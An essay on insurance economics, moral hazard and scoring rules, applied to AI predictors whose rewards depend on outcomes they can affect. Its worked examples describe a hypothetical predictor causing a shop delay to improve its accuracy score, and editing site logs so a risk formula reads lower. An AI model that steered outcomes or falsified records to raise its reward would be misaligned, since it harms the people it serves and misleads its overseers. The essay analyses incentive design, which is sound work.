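# Predictors That Can Change Outcomes: Insurance, Moral Hazard and AI Systems

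## How insurers predict losses and why insurance changes behaviour

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes on another party's risk of loss in return for a payment called the premium. The economist Richard Zeckhauser writes in *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics* that the buyer pays a small sum to receive benefits if an unlikely but costly event occurs. To set the premium, the insurer has to estimate how likely the event is and how much it will cost, and its profit depends on how accurate those estimates are.

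An insurer can also change the losses it is trying to predict, for example by inspecting a boiler, paying for a burglar alarm, or refusing to cover a warehouse without sprinklers. Some AI systems are in a similar position because their training rewards them according to outcomes they can affect. Here, a *predictor* is a person, firm or AI system that estimates the chance of an outcome and whose pay or training depends on the result. An *intervention* is anything a predictor does, apart from issuing the forecast, to change the chance or size of the outcome. Insurance is a good place to start because its contracts are explicit, its stakes are in money, and economists have studied its incentives closely since the 1960s.

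### Expected loss, premium and margin

The basic quantity is the *expected loss*, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A car worth 10,000 with a 5% chance of theft in a year has an expected loss of 500.

Nobody can say whether a thief will take a particular car. What an insurer can do is look at past thefts of similar cars in similar places and predict the total across many policies. If it covers 10,000 such cars, and the thefts are independent of one another, it should expect 500 thefts a year, and in about nineteen years out of twenty the count will fall between 457 and 543. An owner facing a small chance of losing everything has become, for the insurer, a fairly steady bill of about 5 million. (Independence matters here. One organised gang, or one hailstorm if the policy covers hail, can hit hundreds of cars together.)

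The premium has to cover the expected loss plus the cost of running the business. Owners will pay somewhat more than 500 because most people are risk-averse: they prefer a certain small cost to a gamble with the same average. What the insurer keeps is the *underwriting margin*, the premium minus the claims and prevention costs it pays. For one policy the expected margin is

P − qL − k,

where P is the premium, q the probability of a loss, L the amount the insurer pays if the loss happens, and k whatever it spends on prevention. If it quotes 400 for the car, it loses 100 on average. If it quotes 700, a rival will probably take the customer. So competition gives the insurer a reason to get q right, but the formula also contains a second way to make money, which is to lower q.

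### Moral hazard before and after a loss

*Moral hazard* is a change in behaviour that happens because someone else bears part of its cost. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, divide it by timing. Before a loss, an insured person takes less care because they pay the full price of a precaution but get only part of the benefit. After a loss, they claim more. For example, someone whose policy pays for treatment will use more of it.

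The phrase "moral hazard" came into frequent use in the insurance trade in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Economists mostly don't mean it as an accusation, though it sounds like one. Parra and Winter trace the economic analysis to Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care, in which he asked why markets fail to offer complete cover. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that complete cover might not be desirable. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Pauly's view that heavier use of care by the insured is a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". In a pool of 10,000 people, a patient who uses an extra 100 units' worth of care adds only 0.01 units to their own premium. No member gains by holding back alone, even though everyone might prefer a pool in which all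 members held back.

Insurance also has a measurable effect on behaviour after a loss. A Cato Institute review quotes the economist Amy Finkelstein's conclusion that Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, raises annual medical spending by about 25%. The same review cites the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned families to plans with different charges and found a price elasticity of demand of about 0.2, meaning a 10% rise in price cuts use by about 2%. Neither figure measures how much of the extra care was wasted, and some of it will be care that people needed and could not otherwise afford.

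### Who is the agent?

Economists treat this as a case of the *principal–agent problem*, in which a principal relies on an agent who has different interests and whose actions the principal cannot fully observe. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the examples of an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client and a doctor treating a patient. The principal can't pay for effort directly, so they have to pay for results, which depend partly on luck.

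In the textbook insurance model, the insurer is the principal and the policyholder is the agent, because the hidden action is the policyholder's carelessness. When the insurer is the one acting, the policyholder becomes the principal and the insurer becomes the agent. The insurer, as the predictor, ought to serve the policyholder's interests, and the open question is how it uses its power over the loss. This second arrangement applies to AI systems, where the principal is usually the user.

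### A lock for the car

Suppose a lock costing 100 would cut the chance of theft from 5% to 3%. The expected loss falls from 500 to 300, so the lock saves 200 on average and is worth buying.

An uninsured owner buys the lock, but a fully insured owner whose premium doesn't depend on it has nothing to gain and doesn't buy it. This is moral hazard before a loss, and it doesn't require dishonesty.

One remedy is a *deductible*, a fixed amount of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible of d, the lock saves the owner 2% of d on average. An owner who cares only about average cost therefore buys it unaided only if 0.02 × d is more than 100, which requires a deductible above 5,000, half the value of the car. The threshold is slightly lower for a cautious owner, at about 4,780 for someone with 50,000 in wealth and logarithmic utility, a standard model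 of risk aversion. In both cases the owner keeps much of the risk that they bought insurance to avoid.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed why policyholders should pay a deductible rather than a percentage of every loss when precautions change the chance of an accident but not its severity. His later lecture explains this with a break-in. A break-in is evidence about whether the householder took precautions, but the amount stolen adds no further evidence. The householder should therefore pay a fixed sum if a break-in happens, and the insurer should pay the rest of the loss.

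In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. A burglar alarm is self-protection, while sprinklers are self-insurance because they limit the damage from a fire but don't prevent it. A deductible does little to encourage owners to install sprinklers, because once the damage passes the deductible, the owner no longer has a financial reason to limit it.

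Parra and Winter show that under moral hazard it is always worth having some insurance, but never full insurance. In their proof, care varies continuously, so leaving the owner a small share of the loss always makes the owner a little more careful. But the owner of the lock example can only buy the lock or not buy it. A deductible of 1,000 would expose the owner to more risk without leading them to buy the lock, which is worse than full cover.

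The insurer can also give the owner a reason to buy the lock if it can check for one. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed separately the cases where the insurer does and doesn't observe care. An insurer that can see the lock can charge 300 with it and 500 without it, so a fully insured owner saves 200 on the premium by spending 100 on the lock. Insurance may even encourage precautions. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, notes Ehrlich and Becker's surprising finding that insurance and self-protection can be complements. An uninsured owner who buys a lock and loses the car anyway is down 10,100, which might deter a nervous person, while an insured owner who buys one is certain to get the discount. Holmstrom proved that any additional information about the agent's action (here, the owner's precautions),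 however imperfect, can make both parties better off.

### The insurer's own reason to act

When the fully insured owner won't buy the lock, the insurer can still gain by buying it. The insurer has collected a premium of 500 and expects to pay 500 in claims. If it spends 100 on the lock, expected claims fall to 300 and its expected margin rises from zero to 100. The clause that transfers the loss to the insurer gives the owner a reason to take too little care, which is moral hazard, and gives the insurer an opposing reason to intervene.

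The table compares the arrangements, assuming that insurers charge just enough to break even, counting any lock they pay for.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Owner's expected total cost | Owner's share if a theft happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, no lock | 5% | 500 | 10,000 |
| No insurance, owner buys lock | 3% | 400 | 10,000 |
| Full cover, no lock | 5% | 500 | 0 |
| Deductible just above 5,000, owner buys lock | 3% | 400 | About 5,000 |
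| Full cover, insurer pays for lock | 3% | 400 | 0 |

The owner does best in the last row, and no deductible can match that result. This is the basic case for letting a predictor intervene, because whoever bears the loss also controls the precaution and the principal carries no risk.

This depends on some generous assumptions, including that the insurer passes the saving on. A Cato Institute article on insurance as a substitute for regulation describes two motives insurers have for preventing losses. Before the sale, an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, cut its premium and win customers. After the sale, the insurer has already been paid, so it keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss. In the second case, the car's owner still pays 500 and benefits only by avoiding the nuisance of a theft.

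Sharing the loss can also leave neither the owner nor the insurer with enough reason to prevent it. A lock that costs 150 is still worth buying, since it saves 200. But the owner will buy it only if the deductible is above 7,500, and the insurer will pay for it only if the deductible is below 2,500. Between those figures, neither party's share of the saving covers the price of the lock, so nobody buys it unless they agree to split the bill.

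The insurer counts only what it has to pay, so it has no financial reason to care about the owner's ruined holiday or how irritating the lock is to use. Whether it wants fewer losses at all depends on how its premiums are set. Parra and Winter point out that limited liability can also tempt an insurer to take excessive risks itself.

Still, some customers may be buying the intervention as much as the cover. Parra and Winter raise the old question of why large companies insure against fires when their shareholders can spread that risk by owning shares in many companies. They suggest that the companies are buying risk management from a specialist, so that each doesn't have to build its own expertise in fire. This is a conjecture, but it fits the example, because the insurer may simply know more about locks than the customer does.

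### Paying for an accurate forecast

An insurer earns a margin, while other predictors earn a score for accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for grading forecasts that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, provided that they can't affect the outcome.

The standard example for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed the original version in 1950. If the forecaster reports probability p, the penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance that a car will be stolen during the year receives a penalty of 0.0025 if it isn't stolen and 0.9025 if it is.

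To see why honesty pays, let q be the true probability. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a forecaster does best by reporting truthfully. Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster who believed the chance of theft was 5% would do best by reporting 0%.

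The second term, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is, and someone who only issues forecasts cannot change it. If the forecaster can also change q, they can change this term, so the guarantee of honesty is no longer enough to predict how they will behave.

### Where an AI system resembles an insurer

A delivery firm might use an AI system that estimates whether each parcel will arrive late and also assigns the drivers. During training, its developers score its behaviour and adjust the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score might reward accurate estimates or penalise parcels recorded as late in the firm's log. Either way, the score depends on outcomes the system can change, just as the insurer's margin depends on thefts the insurer can prevent. The *payment rule* is the formula that turns forecasts, outcomes or records into reward. It determines the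 system's reward in the way that the premium and the claims determine the insurer's margin.

The comparison is useful but inexact. The car owner agreed to a premium, could have compared quotes, and can leave next year. The person waiting for a parcel negotiated nothing with the AI system, and has no price to bargain over if they want a share of the savings or object to its methods. Parra and Winter distinguish moral hazard from other side effects by whether the decision-maker has a contract with the person who bears the cost. By that standard, some harms from AI systems are closer to pollution than to moral hazard, and better contracts won't address them.

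Insurers also need a licence, and regulators limit how much they can invest in risky assets, because an insurer that fails leaves its policyholders unpaid. Regulators can oversee an AI system because of its use, in medicine for instance, but predicting and acting together don't by default make a system subject to licensing or supervision.

The range of possible actions seems to be the hardest difference to fix. A car insurer can require a lock, fit a tracker, offer a discount or dispute a claim, and an experienced regulator could list most of its options. In the standard model, as Holmström describes it, the principal knows the agent's preferences and they agree on how each action changes the odds, so the principal can work out what the agent will do under a given contract. Calculating the deductible of 5,000, for example, required knowing what the lock cost and how many thefts it would stop.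 An AI system that can write software, send messages and edit files may have thousands of ways to change an outcome or the log of it, and the people who choose how to reward it may not have thought of the easiest one.

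## What different payment rules reward when a predictor can act

A predictor with only three or four possible actions can help or harm its principal, depending on how the principal pays it. An example with made-up prices makes the incentives easy to calculate.

A company is building a shop and will lose 100 if it opens late. The chance of that is 0.6, so the expected loss is 60. The company hires a predictor that estimates this chance and can also lower it by chasing suppliers or raise it by delaying paperwork. Either action costs the predictor 5 times the change in probability. It can lower the chance to as little as 0.1, which costs 2.5, or raise it to as much as 0.9, which costs 1.5. Chasing suppliers also causes the company inconvenience equivalent to a loss of 20, because its staff have to take deliveries at night. None of the payment rules below includes that 20.

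Suppose also that the predictor cares only about its own reward. It will then *steer*, meaning that it will change an outcome because doing so raises its reward. A decent consultant wouldn't delay a shop for a slightly better score, so this assumption describes many people poorly. It is more worrying for an AI system whose training has favoured whatever behaviour scored best.

### Paying for accuracy

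Suppose the company pays the predictor 30, minus 100 times its Brier penalty. If p is the chance of a late opening, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − p). This is 0.24 when p is 0.6, and 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. The predictor therefore expects to earn 6 if it leaves the project alone and p stays at 0.6, but 21 if it makes the outcome more certain by moving p to either 0.1 or 0.9.

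The predictor is paid the same at 0.1 and 0.9, but 0.9 is closer and so costs less to reach. After costs, it keeps 19.5 if it delays the shop and 18.5 if it speeds the shop up, so it chooses delay. This earns the predictor 1 more, but makes the company's total cost (expected loss, the predictor's pay and any trouble with deliveries) 111 instead of 51.

A predictor that learns by making small changes is even less likely to find the helpful option. Lowering the chance from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the expected penalty slightly, to 0.25, and the penalty doesn't fall below its starting value until the chance is below 0.4. Raising the chance instead reduces the penalty with every step.

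The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the chance of delay had been 0.4, 0.1 would have been closer and the same payment would have favoured prevention. It would also favour fitting the car lock from the earlier example, since cutting the chance of theft from 5% to 3% lowers the expected penalty from 0.0475 to 0.0291. Most insured losses are rare, and for rare losses the easiest way to make the outcome more predictable is usually to prevent the loss.

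The choice of scoring rule can matter too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper rules as rewards for training a language model on news events that had already happened. One of them, Beta(2,8), is asymmetric. Under the usual definition of the beta family, it gives most weight to distinctions between low probabilities. An honest forecaster's expected penalty, in that rule's own units, is about 0.080 at 0.6, 0.072 at 0.1 and 0.020 at 0.9. In the shop example, this rule would give the predictor very little reason to prevent the delay and much more reason to cause it.

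A predictor that can choose its questions may not need to interfere with the project to score well. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster with an average Brier penalty of p(1 − p) should avoid any question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. Someone with an average of 0.09 should refuse every question whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. The shop falls in that range, so the company gets no forecast for the project it is worried about.

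Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an agent optimising for accuracy also has a reason to use its advice to push its principal towards actions with more predictable results.

### Locking the forecast before acting

The company might want to lock the forecast early, so that the predictor can't revise it once the outcome is obvious. Suppose the predictor honestly reports 0.6, the company locks that number, and the predictor then gets its chance to act. Its penalty will be 0.16 if the shop opens late and 0.36 if it opens on time, so the expected penalty is

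0.16p + 0.36(1 − p).

The penalty falls as p rises and reaches its lowest value, 0.16, when the loss is certain. The predictor can only move p between 0.1, where the penalty is 0.34, and 0.9, where it is 0.18. After costs, causing the delay now earns the predictor 10.5, doing nothing earns it 6, and preventing the delay loses it 6.5. Prevention was almost as profitable as causing the delay when the predictor could still revise its forecast, but locking the forecast at 0.6 has made prevention the worst choice.

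For any locked forecast f, raising the probability of the loss, p, by one unit changes the expected penalty by 1 − 2f. A forecast above 0.5 therefore rewards the predictor for making the loss more likely, and one below 0.5 rewards making it less likely. At exactly 0.5, the penalty is the same whether or not the loss occurs.

But a predictor that plans ahead would report 0.9 instead of 0.6 and then cause the delay, for the same 19.5 as before. The harm specific to the lock arises when the predictor forecasts in good faith and only later discovers, or starts to consider, that it can act.

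Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, describe a milder case in which a worker forecasts when she will take a photograph the next day. She expects sun with probability 0.7, cloud with 0.2 and rain with 0.1. She prefers to work in the daytime if it is sunny and at night if it rains. If it is cloudy, she has no preference and plans to toss a coin, so she declares an 80% chance of working in the daytime.

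Under one proper scoring rule, that declaration earns her 4.85 if she works in the daytime and 1.21 if she works at night. On a cloudy day, she no longer wants to toss the coin, because her forecast earns her more if she works in the daytime. She therefore works in the daytime, which means the true chance was 90% rather than 80%.

Oka and colleagues prove that a worker who takes this into account will make a declaration that she then has reason to carry out, if the rule is strictly proper (an honest report is the only best one). This suits someone scheduling photographs, who mainly wants workers to turn up when they said they would, but not a company waiting for its shop. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) had already warned, in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, that a prediction market on a product's release may encourage sabotage.

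### Paying a premium or a percentage

Now suppose the company pays a fixed premium of 70 and the predictor covers the loss. The predictor expects to keep 10 if it does nothing, 60 if the chance of a loss falls to 0.1, and −20 if it rises to 0.9. Chasing the suppliers to prevent the loss leaves it with 57.5 after costs, so it does that. Because it covers the full loss of 100, each 0.01 reduction in the chance of a loss is worth 1 to it, and it would still choose prevention if intervening cost nearly twenty times as much.

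The customer shares in the saving only if it can negotiate a lower premium, as with a lock that an insurer buys after the sale. Until then, it still pays a premium of 70 plus 20 for the night deliveries, for a total of 90. With enough competition, the premium might fall to 12.5, which would cover the expected loss of 10 and the 2.5 spent on prevention. The customer's total would then be 32.5, including the night deliveries.

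Using night deliveries for prevention makes the company and the predictor better off combined only if the deliveries cost the company less than 47.5. The predictor would order them even if they cost the company 200.

A percentage fee reverses the incentive. If the company pays 10% of the expected loss, the predictor gets 6 at a probability of 0.6, 1 at 0.1 and 9 at 0.9. Delaying the shop leaves the predictor with 7.5 after costs, 1.5 more than doing nothing, and raises the company's total cost from 66 to 99. This assumes someone else calculates the expected loss. If the predictor's own estimate sets the fee, it can report 0.9 and collect 9 without interfering with the project. A monopoly insurer may also gain from greater risk in some circumstances, even though it pays the claims.

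### Paying for a low estimate

The company could instead reward the predictor for reducing the estimated risk. Suppose it pays 40 × (1 − r), where r is the risk a formula estimates from records such as the site log and delivery notes. Initially r is 0.6, so the predictor would earn 16. If it prevents the delay, r falls to 0.1 once the records reflect this, and the predictor earns 36, or 33.5 after costs.

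The predictor could produce the same estimate by editing the log. If that costs only 1, the predictor keeps 35, and the true chance of delay is still 0.6. The company pays 36 for a reassuring estimate and still expects to lose 60, for a total of 96. It may also cancel a backup plan that it would have kept had it known the true risk. Health insurers face a related choice when their payments depend on diagnosis codes.

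Editing the record pays best here because it costs less than prevention. If audits raised its expected cost above 2.5, prevention would pay better under the same formula. The other rules have the same weakness to some degree, because they all need someone to record whether the shop opened late. For example, a predictor that covers the loss might find it cheaper to dispute the company's claim than to chase the suppliers.

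### The four rules side by side

The table gives the predictor's expected reward after its costs, assuming it can revise its forecast after acting. Only the last row includes the option of editing records. Wherever the predictor chases suppliers, the company's total includes the 20 of trouble this causes.

| Payment rule | Leave at 0.6 | Lower to 0.1 | Raise to 0.9 | Predictor's choice | Company's total cost: no action → predictor's choice |
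|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 6 | 18.5 | 19.5 | Cause delay | 66 → 111 |
| Fixed premium, predictor covers loss | 10 | 57.5 | −21.5 | Prevent delay | 70 → 90 |
| 10% of expected loss | 6 | −1.5 | 7.5 | Cause delay | 66 → 99 |
| Low estimate from records | 16 | 33.5 | 2.5 | Edit records (35) | 76 → 96 |

The company ends up worse off in every row. In the premium row, though, prevention saves 50 in expected losses for 22.5 in costs and trouble, so both sides could come out ahead if they shared the saving. In the other three rows, the predictor's choice lowers the combined payoff of the company and the predictor.

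Whether a predictor acts depends on the price of acting as well as the payment rule. If intervention cost 60 per unit instead of 5, the predictor would not change the true probability under the accuracy score or the percentage fee, because the gains wouldn't cover the cost. Only the premium would still lead it to act, and it would act to prevent the delay. A weak incentive in the wrong direction may therefore do no harm while actions are expensive, but do harm once they become cheap. This seems particularly relevant to AI systems, which can often send a hundred emails for less than a consultant charges to send one.

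A principal can also combine the rules. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes paying the predictor mainly according to how much the principal benefits, plus an accuracy bonus too small to change which action is best.

### Which AI training signals resemble these rules

Of these payment rules, the accuracy score is the closest to current AI practice, because developers already train forecasting systems on Brier scores. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search for news and forecast events listed on Polymarket, a prediction market, with the negative Brier score as its main reward. The events had already happened, and the search tool returned only articles available by the forecast date. The model could therefore find better evidence but couldn't change the outcome, so the usual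 argument for proper scoring still applies. On one set of later test questions, its average Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, where lower is better and the maximum is 2 for questions with several possible answers.

A system trained on past events may have a different shortcut, which is to recall the answer instead of forecasting it. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that questions with known answers may appear in the text a model learned from. Ye and colleagues avoided this by training only on events from after the model's release.

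*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains on live events, which comes closer to the locked forecast. At 8 p.m. it collects questions that should have answers the next day, and the model searches the web and commits to a probability. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the outcomes and computes the rewards. The model cannot exploit the time in between, because all it can do is search before it forecasts. If developers gave it an email account and let it keep working after the forecast, it would be in the same position as the predictor with the locked 0.6.

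Rewards for measured outcomes are more like the premium. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a standard way of training reasoning models, which gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. A reward for code that passes its tests or parcels that arrive on time has the same structure. The system earns more when good outcomes become more common, and its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. The resemblance to a premium is only partial, because what an insurer pays on a claim is tied to the customer's loss, whereas developers can set a reward at any size.

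Some developers combine the two signals. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared a Brier reward with one that added a point for a correct answer. Its hypothesis was that the Brier score alone might discourage exploration, because being right changes the score little when the model's confidence is low. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples, and its accuracy improved more than with the Brier score alone. Answering "Unknown" looks a little like skipping hard questions, as Sempere and Lawsen's forecaster does.

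Few people would choose to reward an AI system for higher risk, so a deliberate equivalent of the percentage fee is harder to find. Developers could create such a reward by accident if they rewarded a maintenance system for each fault it repaired, because more faults would mean more reward.

Payment for a low estimate resembles training in which another model judges the quality of the work. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting model whose reward came from a judge that never saw how events turned out. The judge scored the model's searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and running notes, and gave −1 for serious violations such as invented facts. Chai and colleagues had a good reason to leave outcomes out, because in the 150 attempts they examined at 30 live questions, those with flawed reasoning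 reached the right answer about as often as those without detected errors.

This kind of reward doesn't give the model credit for changing an event, but it does depend on text the model writes, so a model could raise its score by making its notes look better than its research. In this experiment, the judge's scores seem to have been useful. The best version had an average Brier penalty of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.162 for the same model before the judged training. Because that test used real outcomes, polished notes alone couldn't have produced the improvement.

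Human judges can create a similar incentive. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. They propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset instead, so that the consequences of using its predictions never affect its reward. None of the four rules would apply to such a predictor, although Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still build it into a system that acts.

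### Questions to ask about a payment rule

The principal can often calculate whether a predictor gains from more or less risk. In the shop example, the predictor's pay changes by −100 per unit of p under the premium and by +10 under the percentage fee. Under the accuracy score, the rate is 100(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 0.5 and positive above it. Someone who tested that rule only on rare losses would see it encourage prevention and might wrongly conclude that it always does.

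The principal also has to ask which profitable action is easiest for the predictor, and that question is harder to answer. Besides speeding up or delaying the project, the predictor might refuse to answer, influence the person making the decision or edit the log. These actions differ in difficulty, and a new software tool or a password can suddenly change how difficult each one is.

A forecaster's incentives depend on when the payment arrives as well as when the company locks the forecast. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who was asked whether the American government would sue a large technology company within four years. He wrote that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" would probably come only years later, when he wouldn't care about his forecasts. A proper scoring rule can still fail to encourage honesty if the forecaster mainly cares about his score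 for the result that would come sooner.

Costs that the payment leaves out may be the hardest to see from the predictor's results. The night deliveries cost the company 20, but they don't appear in the forecast, the claims or the site log. The company would have to ask its staff about the deliveries, use their answer to put a price on them, and charge that amount to the predictor.

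## When an insurer gains by preventing losses and when it gains from more risk

In the shop example, the predictor that covered the loss gained from every reduction in risk, because the company had already agreed to pay it 70. An insurer also has to sell next year's policies, and customers who face less risk will pay less for them. A fall in risk can raise an insurer's profit if it comes after the customer agrees to the premium, but lower it if it comes before.

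### Before and after the sale

Take the car worth 10,000 with a 5% chance of theft. Suppose its owner would pay at most 824 for full cover, and that only one insurer operates in the town. The insurer charges 824 and expects to pay 500 in claims, which leaves an expected margin of 324. The insurer could, at no cost to itself, persuade the council to run a campaign that cuts the chance of theft to 3% for every car in town, insured or not.

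If the campaign starts just after the owner has paid, the premium stays at 824, expected claims fall to 300 and the margin rises to 524. If it starts before the sale, the owner knows that thefts have become rarer and will pay only 503. The margin is then 203, so the insurer loses about 120 per policy even though the campaign cost it nothing. With yearly policies, a permanent fall in thefts raises the insurer's profit by 200 in the first year and lowers it by about 120 in each later year. By the end of the third year, the insurer has made less in total than it would have without the campaign.

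The result changes if only policyholders benefit. Suppose the insurer fits a tracker that owners can't buy for themselves, and this cuts the risk of theft from 5% to 3%. The amount customers will pay depends on the risk they would face without the insurer, and an owner who refuses insurance still faces a 5% chance of theft. The insurer can therefore go on charging 824 and keep the larger margin every year, less the cost of the tracker.

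### How much risk suits a monopolist

Schlesinger and Venezian analysed this problem in 1986. In *Ex ante loss control by insurers* (1990), they concluded that insurers don't always have a reason to invest in making losses less likely, even though insurers lobby for safety measures such as airbags. Soetevent and Zhou (2015), in *Loss Modification Incentives for Insurers Under Expected Utility and Loss Aversion*, set out the model and calculated how much risk the insurer would choose.

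A customer has wealth W and may lose an amount L with probability p. A monopolist offers full cover at the highest premium the customer will accept, R(p). That premium makes the customer equally happy with and without insurance:

U(W − R) = (1 − p)U(W) + pU(W − L),

where U measures how much the customer values a given level of wealth. The insurer then chooses p to make its expected margin, R(p) − pL, as large as possible.

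To get numbers, the model needs a particular U. One common choice is *constant absolute risk aversion*, under which people will pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble however rich they are. A single number, θ, measures how cautious they are. The highest acceptable premium is then

R(p) = (1/θ) ln(1 − p + pe^(θL)),

and the insurer's margin is largest at

p* = 1/(θL) − 1/(e^(θL) − 1).

At this probability, a small increase in risk raises the premium and expected claims by the same amount. At lower probabilities, the premium rises faster than expected claims, so the insurer gains from more risk.

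The car owner's figures are based on θL = 1, which makes p* about 0.42. The table shows what the insurer can earn at different levels of risk.

| Chance of theft | Highest premium the owner accepts | Expected claims | Insurer's expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 503 | 300 | 203 |
| 5% | 824 | 500 | 324 |
| 20% | 2,954 | 2,000 | 954 |
| 42% | 5,433 | 4,200 | 1,233 |
| 60% | 7,085 | 6,000 | 1,085 |
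| 90% | 9,347 | 9,000 | 347 |

The margin is highest at intermediate probabilities of theft because the insurer earns its money from uncertainty. If theft is impossible, there is nothing to insure, and if it is certain, nobody will pay more than the car is worth. When θL is small, the margin is approximately θL²p(1 − p)/2, which is highest at p = 1/2. The factor p(1 − p) is also an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty, but a monopoly insurer gains by making it larger.

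Soetevent and Zhou note that the insurer gains if customers believe a loss is more likely, even when the real risk hasn't changed. An owner who thinks the chance of theft is 8% will pay 1,288. If the true chance is still 5%, the insurer's margin more than doubles to 788.

### When customers benefit from the monopolist

A monopolist that starts above p* has a reason to prevent losses, and some economists have argued that customers may benefit from insurers with market power. This argument seems strongest when customers are very cautious and the loss is large, because p* is then low. With θ = 0.3 and L = 40, it is only about 0.08.

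Suppose the initial risk in that case is 0.5. The customer will pay 37.7 and expected claims are 20, so the insurer's margin is 17.7. If the insurer cuts the risk to 0.08, expected claims fall to 3.3 but the customer will still pay 31.7, so the margin rises to 28.4. The customer fears the loss so much that removing most of the risk lowers what the insurer can charge by only 6.

Competing insurers would have left the risk at 0.5 and charged 20. The customer has full cover in either market, so only the price matters. The monopolist charges 31.7, while a competitive insurer charges 40 times the initial risk. The monopolist is therefore cheaper only if the initial risk exceeds about 0.79, and few people insure against a loss that likely.

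The customer in this example is also implausible, since they would pay 31.7 to avoid an expected loss of 3.3. Soetevent and Zhou acknowledge that this way of modelling risk aversion implies absurd behaviour when losses are large, so they tried other models, including one in which the loss is a share of the customer's wealth. The best probability for the insurer fell far below one half only when customers were highly risk-averse and stood to lose at least 95% of what they had. In a model where losses weigh 2.25 times as much as equal gains, a figure common in experiments, the best probability was between 0.4 and 0.5.

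Most everyday insured risks are well below those levels, which is why Soetevent and Zhou conclude that a monopolist will often want more risk. But this assumes the insurer can change the probability for free. In the car example, raising the chance of theft from 5% to 6% is worth 57 per policy, so a method isn't worth using if it costs more than that, including the expected cost of prosecution. The model also assumes full cover and full information on both sides, which leaves out deductibles and careless customers. A customer who doesn't know that thefts have fallen will keep paying the old premium, so the insurer can profit even from prevention done before the sale.

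The basic version also assumes that all customers are alike, so a lower premium never brings in anyone new. The Cato Institute article on insurance and regulation argues that insurers want safer behaviour partly because it makes cover affordable to more people. Soetevent and Zhou also simulated markets of 1,000 customers who differed in caution, about a fifth of whom went without insurance. The best probability stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. That weakens the affordability argument somewhat, but the simulated customers all had the same wealth, so the simulations didn't test whether prevention helps insurers reach people who can't afford a policy.

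### What competition changes

Competition stops an insurer from charging the highest price a customer would accept, so it removes most of the gain from raising risk. It also removes much of the gain from lowering risk. Soetevent and Zhou explain that under perfect competition, rivals immediately undercut any insurer whose margin grows because it has prevented losses.

The problem is worse when prevention also helps other insurers. Suppose the campaign against car theft costs 1 million and protects 10,000 cars, saving 2 million in expected claims in the first year. A single insurer covering every car would pay for it if premiums were already fixed. But if ten insurers each cover 1,000 cars, an insurer that funded the campaign alone would spend 1 million to save 200,000. They could split the bill, but each would prefer the others to pay.

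A lock on one customer's car is easier to finance, because the insurer that buys it gets the first year's saving. But a lock that costs 300 and lasts five years pays for itself only if the customer stays for at least two. If the customer leaves, a competitor may collect the rest of the benefit. Market power therefore gives an insurer more reason to prevent losses under policies it has already sold, but also more reason to welcome risk before it sells the next ones.

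### Making losses larger

An insurer can also gain by changing the size of a loss. Schlesinger and Venezian found that an insurer can have an incentive to shrink small losses and enlarge large ones. In the approximation above, the margin is proportional to L², so doubling the loss quadruples the margin. People will pay much more than the expected loss to insure against a large loss, but only slightly more than the expected loss to insure against a small one.

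Hinloopen and Soetevent (2020), in *(Non-)Insurance Markets, Loss Size Manipulation and Competition*, considered losses so small that nobody would bother to insure them, such as a lost umbrella. An insurer that could make such a loss expensive enough would create a market for itself, even without causing more losses. For example, it might send all its customers to expensive repairers until the cheap ones closed, so that uninsured people faced higher bills too.

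Student volunteers at the University of Amsterdam played for money over 30 rounds in a test of the idea. Each market had five customers and one or two insurers. Customers received €20 per round and faced a 60% chance of losing some or all of it. The insurers set the premium and the size of the possible loss, and could reduce that loss to zero for free.

In markets with one insurer, the average loss over the last 15 rounds was €16.44 and the average premium was €11.59. Customers could expect to keep €9.22 of their €20. They would have kept all €20 if the insurer had set the loss to zero, but then nobody would have needed insurance.

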